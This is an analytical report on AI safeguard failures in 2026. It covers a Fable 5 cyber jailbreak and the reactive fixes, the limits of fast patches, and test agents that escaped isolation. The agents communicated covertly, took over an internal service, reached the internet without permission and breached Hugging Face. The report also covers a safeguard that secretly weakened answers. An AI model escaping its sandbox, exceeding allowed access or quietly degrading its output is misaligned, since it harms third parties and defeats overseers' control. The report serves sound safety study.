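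CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. It also proposes four criteria, one of which, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. It would have helped describe the UK institute's progress from single answers to parts of longer tasks in about two days.

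### How much the bypass counts against the testing

People will probably find some minor bypass of any popular model soon after launch, however carefully the developer tested it. Suppose, using invented numbers again, that this happens within days to 90% of adequately tested models and 99% of the others. The ratio is 90 ÷ 99, or about 0.91, so a minor bypass would lower an observer's probability that the model was adequately tested from 50% to about 48%. A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence of inadequate testing. If one appears within days for 20% of adequately tested models and 80% of the others, it would lower that probability from 50% to 20%.

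According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30. This is weaker evidence than it would normally be three weeks after a launch, because the public had been able to use the model for less than four days. Specialists kept testing during the suspension, but far fewer people were looking for jailbreaks.

The testing seems to meet some of the conditions for adequacy better than others. Anthropic clearly foresaw the general hazard and built a remedy before launch. But its test tasks focused on plainly offensive work, such as writing ransomware and breaking into systems, while the Amazon bypass involved work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic had some warning about that area, because ALICE, one of the outside testing firms, had found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently, though it could not get the model to complete any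 of the assigned tasks.

Much of the outside testing used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in, so it only partly met the condition of testing the system as shipped. The launch decision is the weakest point, because Anthropic went ahead while the UK institute was still making progress and did not publish what result would have made it wait. It may have judged that an attacker who needed days of expert work was an acceptable risk. That judgment is defensible, but publishing a fixed threshold would have let outsiders check it.

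The safeguard seems to have failed on requests near the limit of what it was built to block, and there is no public evidence from June that it failed against the most dangerous ones. Anthropic was less prepared for a disagreement over what such a failure meant. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected. But the two had no shared standard for which bypasses would justify taking the model offline.

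The new classifier was a reactive fix, since Anthropic built it after Amazon's report and aimed it at the reported behavior. It took under three weeks, partly because Anthropic already had a working system of classifiers to extend. The fix is not good evidence that Anthropic came to see the bypass as dangerous. The company still described the behavior as routine defensive work when it announced the fix, and it had a strong commercial reason to satisfy the government whether or not it agreed.

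### The hidden limits on AI development

Another of Fable 5's launch safeguards caused trouble for a different reason. Anthropic worried that the model could help other developers build powerful AI systems without adequate protections, so it limited the model's help with work such as designing the computer systems used to train large models. In the original card, Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." Someone asking for such help could have received a deliberately weaker answer without knowing it.

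After strong objections, Anthropic changed the safeguard within two days. Fable 5 would now switch to an Opus model for these requests, as it already did for hacking and biology, and tell the user. Anthropic probably made the change quickly because it could reuse that arrangement.

Nobody had bypassed this safeguard. More red teaming would not have prevented the dispute, because people objected to a policy of secrecy that Anthropic had chosen and disclosed on launch day. The reversal was reactive, but it did not fix a fault that tests had missed. The secrecy would also have made the model harder to evaluate, because an outside researcher who got poor results on AI development tasks could not have told whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had weakened its answers.

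On June 11, Anthropic rewrote the card's description of the safeguard, removed a footnote about the earlier version and changed a sentence so that it no longer presented these limits as different in kind from Fable 5's other limits. It recorded the changes in the card's log and kept a section on how the original safeguard might have affected the model's welfare. A reader can tell from the log that the policy changed. But the current card no longer includes the sentence about invisibility, which can still be found in places such as a forum thread where a reader quoted it on launch day.

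### The safeguards since July

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks and promised that a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the new program unusually open. Anyone can submit a finding without a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. However, the program pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's program for biological and chemical weapons still required secrecy in August. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, which seems plausible given how soon the open channel followed the suspension.

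The complaints about false alarms continued. After the model's return, Moussouris criticized "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs while adversaries keep working.

Anthropic later moved partway toward her position. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it still designed the safeguards to block the same risky dual-use exchanges, but it allowed some vulnerability discovery, as it had with Opus 5. So within three months of the order, it was again permitting some of the kind of work that had set off the dispute. This fits its claim that the June behavior was low-risk, though it may also reflect how much other models had improved by then.

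Anthropic's classifiers were still causing problems in the autumn, including false alarms in Opus 5.5 and the November pause on releasing new frontier models. If "critical" in the Opus 5.5 card's statement about critical-severity jailbreaks means the top level of Anthropic's own scale, the statement doesn't rule out a jailbreak at the level below, which the company calls high.

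## Does a fast fix make a system more robust?

Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks, and companies often deal with smaller faults in a day. A fast fix gives attackers less time to use a particular bypass, but it doesn't necessarily leave fewer bypasses for them to find. A company that has shipped 50 fast fixes may just have had many faults to fix.

### How long the system is exposed

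Suppose that someone finds a serious bypass of a model's safeguards every 30 days, and that the company closes each one after three days. The model is then exposed for 10% of the time:

*share of time exposed = days each bypass stays open ÷ days between bypasses*

The company ships about 12 fixes a year, and at the end of the year the share is still 10%. It falls only if the company closes bypasses sooner or if they become rarer. Closing each one in a day and a half would halve the share to 5%, and so would a new bypass every 60 days instead of every 30. (The formula assumes that bypasses never overlap. If they turn up at random, at the same average rate, a few will overlap and the share will be about 9.5%.)

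An attacker has a 10% chance of finding a way in on a random day but will always find one by waiting a month, so short exposures protect better against impulsive misuse than against patient misuse.

Fast fixes also protect better against some harms than others. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, argue that fixing jailbreaks quickly works best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs to use the jailbroken model for a long time. The company can then step in before much damage is done. A fix that takes three days is far too slow if a single answer can cause serious harm.

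The three days should also be counted from when an attacker can first use a bypass, which may be well before the company hears of it. If each bypass circulates privately for 12 days before anyone reports it, the company can truthfully say that it fixes bypasses within three days of a report, but the model is exposed half the time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. In this example, a reporting channel that cut the 12 days to six would reduce exposure more than an instant fix would.

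Users remain exposed until they receive the fix. Beer (2022), a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, described flaws affecting phones with Mali graphics chips. The supplier had already fixed them, but the fixes had not reached phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo. A company that runs its own AI model can update it for everyone at once, unless it has published the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that developers can't patch weaknesses in models they no longer host.

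### How many variants get through

After a company blocks a bypass, attackers try altered versions of it. The 63% chance worked out earlier for Fable 5's new classifier is one case of a general formula, in which a fix blocks each of *k* independent variants with probability *q*:

*chance that at least one gets through = 1 − qᵏ*

| Share of variants that the fix blocks | Attacker tries 10 | Attacker tries 100 | Attacker tries 1,000 |
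|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To hold an attacker who tries 100 variants to a 5% chance of success, a fix would need about a 99.95% chance of blocking each one, however quickly the developer released it.

The formula assumes that the fix is equally likely to block every variant, that it stays the same throughout, and that the company doesn't ban the attacker partway. It also assumes, least realistically, that blocking one variant doesn't change the odds of blocking another. Variants of one bypass share wording or an underlying idea, so a filter that catches one paraphrase will probably catch the next, and a filter that can't decode Morse code will miss every request written in it.

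This greatly affects the result. If a fix blocks 99% of variants on average, and an attacker tries 100 that all succeed or fail together, the chance that any succeeds is only 1%. If exactly one of the 100 always works, and nobody knows in advance which, the chance is 100%. The 63% is therefore useful as a reference point but shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Attackers also don't choose variants at random, and defenses often do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks.

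### Learning from one example

Researchers can measure *q* by testing a fix on held-out variants. Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, did this for six jailbreak strategies. They attacked GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a separate classifier screening the requests. The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. Give the defense one or more successful examples of each strategy.
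2. Have a language model write 1,000 similar jailbreaks for each strategy, aimed at a range of harmful requests.
3. Use these, together with harmless requests, to update the defense. The team tried five ways of doing this.
4. Attack again, with fresh examples of the same strategy and with an altered version that the defense has never seen. For example, a defense that had learned from requests in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII code then faced requests in Morse code.

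Retraining the classifier on one example of each strategy worked best. It cut the success rate of the same strategies by an average of 99.6%, and of the altered versions by 93.6%. Both are large improvements, but the share of successful attacks that still worked after the fix was about 16 times higher for the altered versions (6.4% against 0.4%).

Most of the benefit came from the machine-written examples. When the team retrained the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Another method, which had a language model write text-matching rules, did well against the original strategies, but its performance dropped much more on the altered ones. A company that writes a quick rule for the reported wording may likewise block that wording but do much worse against variations of it.

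All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though retraining the classifier added very few refusals. That small increase probably makes retraining look somewhat better than it is, because the team set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their previous level and drew its harmless training examples from WildChat, the same collection used for the test.

The study dates from November 2024, and its attackers did not adapt to the new defenses. It is still good evidence that even a fix based on one example can work well beyond the reported case, if the company puts effort into generating variants.

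### When a second fix undoes the first

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, tried a much smaller kind of fix. Their "safety policy patch" is a string of 50 learned tokens that goes in front of whatever the user writes and leaves the model itself unchanged. They trained the patch first to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, then to make it prefer those answers to the original model's unsafe ones.

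For Meta's Llama 2, the patch reduced toxic language by 69%. LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable parts to a model, reduced it by 73% but added about 200 times as many parameters. The team tested its toxicity patches on prompts it had kept out of training, and the improvement carried over to a separate dataset. In its tests, patched models also resisted adaptive jailbreaks about as well as the safer models they had learned from.

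The patches had more trouble when the team tried to fix two faults in the same model. On 120 difficult prompts, the unpatched model had a toxic rate of 100%, and the toxicity patch brought it down to 43%. The team then tried several ways of adding a fix for gender bias:

- Training the same patch further on gender bias raised the toxic rate to 58%.
- Adding a second patch behind the first raised it to 83%.
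- Averaging two separately trained patches raised it to 100%, which wiped out the improvement.

Each fix had worked by itself. A company that ships many fast fixes to one model could therefore lose some of its earlier gains without noticing. It is unclear how far this applies to large commercial models, since they are much bigger than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and companies often fix them by other means.

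Used alone, the gender-bias patch cut the toxic rate to zero, but the quality of the text fell sharply. A model can pass a safety test because it no longer writes sensible answers, and Arif and colleagues warn against counting the patch's result as a real improvement.

### What a fix costs in harmless requests

To check for side effects, Arif and colleagues measured the fluency of the text and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The MMLU scores barely changed. But an exam like this contains few questions related to the fault, and harmless requests related to the fault are the ones a fix is most likely to block.

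In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this problem. They ran 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections on eight open models and searched the answers for clear failures, where the model gave usable help with something harmful. After automated filtering and ranking, they checked the worst cases by hand and kept 50 per model, or 400 in total.

For each failure, they generated 29 related prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. Of the ten harmless prompts, five kept the form of the original question but asked about something innocent, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent context. A good repair should make the model refuse the original and its 19 variants while still answering the ten harmless prompts.

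The team tested four repair methods on four of the models. All four methods change the model's internal activity while it runs, which makes a refusal more likely, and leave its weights alone. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the cost can vary:

| Repair method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
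| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |

AST, which pushes the model toward refusal on every prompt, blocked no more harmful requests than AdaSteer but left the model answering fewer than half of the harmless ones. On Google's small Gemma model, that share was only 28.4%. CAST, which acts only when the model's internal activity fits a certain pattern, reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by about 26 percentage points, a drop that MMLU scores alone would not reveal.

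The tradeoff is sometimes milder. On a small Qwen model, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40.1% to 92.5%, while the share of harmless prompts answered fell only from 98.6% to 94.2%. But the same method did much worse on Llama, so a developer can't assume that a repair precise on one model will be precise on another.

In the unrepaired row, Llama already refused about a third of the harmful variants, although every original prompt had worked. An outside tester who tries one paraphrase after a fix and gets a refusal therefore learns very little about the fix.

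The repaired models were also still easy to bypass. With AlphaSteer, Llama failed to refuse 12.3% of the harmful prompts. If the 20 prompts for each failure were independent, at least one would succeed in about 93% of cases (1 − 0.877²⁰). The true figure is probably lower because paraphrases tend to succeed or fail together, but these were simple rewordings that any user could try.

PatchBench is limited evidence about commercial products. Its main tests used small open models, though the team also tested the four methods on the larger Llama 4 Scout. A company may well use a classifier or retraining instead of those methods. Canesse and colleagues also counted a harmless prompt as answered if the model didn't refuse it, so they could have missed answers that had become worse. But their testing method would work for any kind of fix, and it would supply a figure that Anthropic did not publish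 for the repaired Fable 5 classifier.

### What software patches can teach

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have compared AI companies' bug bounties with software makers' programs for reporting vulnerabilities. Software makers have had much longer to learn how fixes fail, and researchers have counted some of those failures.

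Stone (2022), also at Project Zero, studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. Of the 18 detected and disclosed in 2022 by mid-June, at least nine were variants of flaws that makers had already patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days from the year before. In a separate post about one of these cases, Stone (2022) gave the share of variants for 2020 as 25%. The share for all of 2022 was more than 40% of 41 zero-days, according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*.

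A patch can close a reported case and still leave the flaw. In Windows and in Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the developers blocked the route that the demonstration attack took but didn't fix the underlying error, and attackers reached it by another route. In one part of Apple's iOS, the fix checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. The developers of Apple's WebKit browser engine fixed a flaw completely in 2013, but a later change brought it back in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022.

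The 40% and 50% figures are the shares of exploited flaws that were related to old ones, not the shares of patches that failed. Makers may have shipped thousands of sound patches over the same years, and those wouldn't appear in a list of successful attacks. The counts do show that an incomplete patch is useful to attackers, who can start from the old flaw instead of looking for a new one.

Stone acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw completely. Speed may therefore be slight evidence against a thorough fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of narrow fixes ship within three days but only 80% of thorough ones do. An observer who started at even odds should give a fix that ships within three days about a 46% chance of being thorough. A company can avoid the conflict by shipping a narrow fix at once and a broader one later, but outsiders should reserve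 judgment until the broader one arrives.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper, argues that adapting existing vulnerability reporting to AI security is "doomed to fail" because AI systems differ too much from ordinary software. Some of the obstacles it lists are social, such as deciding who owns a vulnerability. The paper seems too pessimistic about reporting as a whole, since companies do act on jailbreak reports. But it is right that repairing a trained model is different from repairing ordinary software.

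A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, correct them and explain why the attack no longer works. A model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, and engineers usually can't point to the few that caused a bad answer. They can change the training or add a filter and then test the result, but the test covers only the prompts they thought to include.

Models also fail unpredictably. Many software flaws produce the same failure every time someone repeats the same steps, while a jailbreak may work on three tries out of ten. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports of flaws in a model's outputs include statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The same statistics are necessary after the fix. If a jailbreak worked 30% of the time, five retries would all fail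 by chance about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) even if nothing had changed, and it takes nine retries to bring that probability below 5%.

Finally, a software patch usually removes something no honest user wanted, such as the ability to write data into the wrong part of memory. But an AI company often has to block requests that resemble useful ones. It can raise *q* as high as it likes by refusing everything on the subject, so a blocking rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

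### Whether safeguards are getting harder to break

Measuring how much work it takes to break a system can show whether it has improved, which counting fixes can't. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer a range of forbidden questions about biological weapons. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

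Fast fixes may account for some of the progress in this area. The institute attributes it to several measures companies had added, including new safety training, real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. Companies made these changes together, so the comparison can't show how much the repairs contributed. It also compares two different systems, so it isn't direct evidence of how a fix changes a single system.

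The institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The gains are also narrow, because a company can make a model much harder to jailbreak for one kind of misuse and leave its other safeguards almost unchanged. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects.

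More capable models don't seem to be automatically more resistant to attacks. When the institute compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attacks, it found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, meaning one accounted for under 10% of the variation in the other). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them.

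The institute's comparison covers systems from 2024 and 2025, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates from December 2025. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives similar grounds for modest optimism about prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. According to the update, the success rate of these attacks had fallen over time as training methods improved.

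In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports running several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimates, in dollars, what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

Developing an attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58, and developing one for hacking alone cost $24. Attacking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. All the weaknesses it found were to known types of attack that other companies already defended against. Some of the attacks used components that anyone could find online in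 about 15 minutes. So the companies with weaker defenses still had many foreseeable faults to fix, however quickly they fixed the reported ones.

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health." Its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The dollar figures also can't be compared with the institute's hours. But a developer could run either test before and after a fix, and a rise in the dollars or hours measured would be much better evidence of robustness than the date the fix shipped.

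### What should accompany a fix

Outsiders should not become more confident in a repaired system until the company can explain what caused the fault. Stone recommends this for software because engineers who understand a flaw can look for others like it, and can tell whether a patch removes the flaw or only blocks the example used to demonstrate it. A model has no faulty line of code to show, so the explanation will usually involve training, data or a filter. For example, OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on a weakened reward signal. Engineers can check such an explanation by reversing the suspected change and seeing whether the fault disappears.

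The company should also publish results on held-out variants, with the number it tested and how it chose them. Even if a fix blocks all 20 variants in a test, and those variants are representative and independent, it could still be letting through up to 14% of others like them. Readers also need to know when each test was built, so they can tell a new test from one that the model may, in effect, have practiced for. In a September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them related to the July attack on Hugging Face. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

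Regression tests, which check that old faults have not come back, should be a permanent part of this work. Each time a company fixes a bypass, it can add the bypass and its variants to a collection and run the whole collection before every later update. A good regression test would have caught the return of WebKit's 2013 flaw, and Arif and colleagues' toxicity results show why a model needs such tests even when the next fix concerns a different subject.

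Testers should also measure the rate of false alarms, using harmless requests that resemble the ones that trigger the fault. Even a low rate can affect many requests. Suppose a coding assistant receives a million harmless requests and 100 attacks a day. A fix that blocks 99% of the attacks and an extra 1% of the harmless requests will stop 99 attacks and turn away 10,000 legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile if the attacks could cause a disaster, but judging it requires both figures.

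Someone outside the company should then test the final version of the fix. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The updates may have been excellent, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word for that.

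The remaining evidence is longer intervals between serious bypasses, which take time to observe. One quiet month is not enough. If bypasses used to appear at random, once every 30 days on average, a month without one would occur 37% of the time even if the system were no better. A 90-day stretch without one would occur only 5% of the time. A quiet period is evidence of improvement only if people are still looking for bypasses as hard as before, so a company that wants credit for it should keep its bug bounty open and report how many attempts it received.

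## What if the incident happens during testing, before any launch?

Pre-launch testing protects the public only if the model can do little harm before launch. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Blocking a launch would not have prevented this, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

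### Why launch can be the wrong line

METR had made the general argument 18 months earlier, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). The paper compares AI models with cars, toys and medical devices, which companies test before selling because the main danger is to the customer. METR argued that a powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it. Someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, even while the company is still training it.

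METR objected to treating an unreleased model as completely safe, and recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, monitor its use inside the company, and publish how they make these decisions. It still wanted developers to keep testing before release, which it considered probably necessary to prevent misuse by customers.

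On this view, the deadline for a safeguard depends on the hazard. A filter that stops customers from getting help with a crime has to work by launch. Protection against theft has to be ready before training produces a model worth stealing, because a company can withdraw a model from customers but cannot get back a stolen copy. Controls on an agent have to work before it gets tools that could affect anyone else.

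The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level, whether or not the company planned to launch it. For models at the lower "High" level, it required safeguards for deployment. OpenAI did not place any model at Critical until September 2026, so the stricter rule would not have covered the tests that went wrong in July.

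### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues recommend for measuring a model's full abilities. But a model without safeguards can also do the most damage if it escapes the test environment.

The agents were not supposed to have access to the open internet, but they got it on July 8. From July 11 to 13, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers, gained administrator-level access to a connected system and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concluded that the agents did this to solve their test tasks. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

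Hugging Face noticed the breach first. OpenAI had received several earlier warnings, which its report dates as follows:

- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
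- **July 4–7:** The agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **July 16–17:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19–21:** After a new alert, OpenAI investigated, linked its agents to the breach and disclosed its role.

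*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

By July the hazard was foreseeable, because it had already appeared in OpenAI's own research environment. The repairs of July 5 and 6 were also narrow. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and restarted the tests on July 7, but by the next day agents were getting out through a different flaw in the same service.

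Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. This is plausible in a large company, but it makes it harder to say when OpenAI "knew". An employee had seen the problem by late May, but the people with the authority to stop the tests apparently did not understand it until after the breach.

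OpenAI also concluded that the system-level guardrails in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. It had built these guardrails to protect customers but had not applied them to its own tests, which is the kind of gap METR had warned about.

Most of this history comes from OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the breach, but not the warnings in May and June or the days when OpenAI had not yet realized that its own agents were responsible.

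### What Anthropic found in its records

Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,000 past evaluation runs. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The incidents went back to April and happened in tests that the company had set up incorrectly.

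Anthropic deserves some credit for finding and reporting these cases itself. But it disclosed them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and about three months after the first incident. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure at least made the review more urgent, though Anthropic may have started it earlier.

The size of the review probably mattered. If each of the three break-ins came from a single run, the rate was one run in 47,000, and a company that checked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. A developer that reports no such incidents should therefore report how many runs it checked and how.

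The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened. Several companies evidently had records of these incidents but hadn't looked at them closely.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

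The company then extended its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, so a company could save a lot of money by quietly weakening its monitoring once public attention moved on.

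OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working toward safety cases of that quality. By November, it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

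OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, brings these changes together. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves from employees to the public. The protections differ by stage, as summarized in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
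|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | The model's own good behavior, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever outside users connect it to | The model's own good behavior, classifiers and investigation afterward |

Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can spot this. Some of these tests replay records of employees' past coding work, much like the deployment simulations described earlier. Testing at this stage is close to METR's minimum, which is testing before widespread internal use.

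The review may be less independent than it sounds. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so some could go ahead without its review. However, OpenAI presents the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the new approach, which suggests that the last review can stop a model.

### A replay and a fresh escape

OpenAI tested the new monitoring on its records of the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

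A second test happened by accident on September 20. While working on a search task, a model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access, which it used to ask an outside chatbot questions. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

The rest of the response went less well. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That is about five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed its staff in August.

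| | Replay of July | September 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Did isolation hold? | Not tested, since the records begin with agents that did escape | No |
| How soon did the alert come? | About 30 minutes after the escape | Within 15 minutes |
| Did people respond? | Not tested | Review began in three minutes |
| Did the work stop in time? | Not tested | Stopped by hand after about 2.5 hours, with no reported damage |

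The September incident is much stronger evidence about the monitoring than the replay is. OpenAI's engineers knew what had happened in July when they built the new system, so the replay resembles testing a patch on the jailbreak that prompted it. In September, the model had a different task and got out another way, so the incident was something like a held-out variant, and nobody had selected it as a case the monitor was likely to catch.

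Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of monitoring systems that work well in general would pass the replay, and so would 80% of systems that recognize little beyond the July attack. An observer who started at even odds and saw a system pass would be only 54% confident that it works in general. If 80% of the good systems but only 20% of the narrow ones would catch the September escape, seeing a system catch it would alone raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 80%.

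A replay also doesn't test how staff would respond to an alert. OpenAI had an alert on June 27, while the earlier activity was still going on, and staff let the run continue. A 30-hour warning in July would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. In September, staff investigated within minutes but still could not stop a run quickly.

Even so, the September escape is a single case. A monitor that caught only one escape in 20 could still have caught this one. If it missed others that month, OpenAI and the public might not know about them yet.

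The evidence on prevention is worse. The replay can't show whether the new isolation would have contained the July agents. Isolation failed again in September, after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening it. The company's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong and the second held. Because OpenAI had stated both assumptions in advance, it could tell which safeguard had failed.

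Whether good detection can make up for weak prevention depends on how quickly a model can do harm:

*margin = time from escape to harm − time to raise an alert − time to stop the model*

In the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. If staff had taken as long to respond as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents more than 27 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face. That response would be too slow to prevent any harm that occurs within about three hours of an alert. More capable agents will probably need less time, so OpenAI can't rely on having a day's warning again.

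OpenAI responded to the September failure by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It added blocks at two independent layers and said it would not resume training the model involved. In November it introduced Control Room, a system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, models in frontier research can't produce output.

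Control Room deals directly with the automatic stop that didn't work. But its 35-second shutdown time starts only once a person or a monitor has decided to intervene, and in September part of the delay came from confusion about whether to stop the run. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or figures on how often it has stopped a job. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to escape the new environment, and the results would be useful evidence on prevention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its isolation is impossible to breach.

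### When a reaction becomes preparation

The July breach prompted OpenAI's overhaul, so the overhaul is not evidence that the company foresaw the breach. It can still be anticipatory for later models, but only if OpenAI finishes it before the next model reaches the stage where it could fail, and only if it covers more than the failure already seen.

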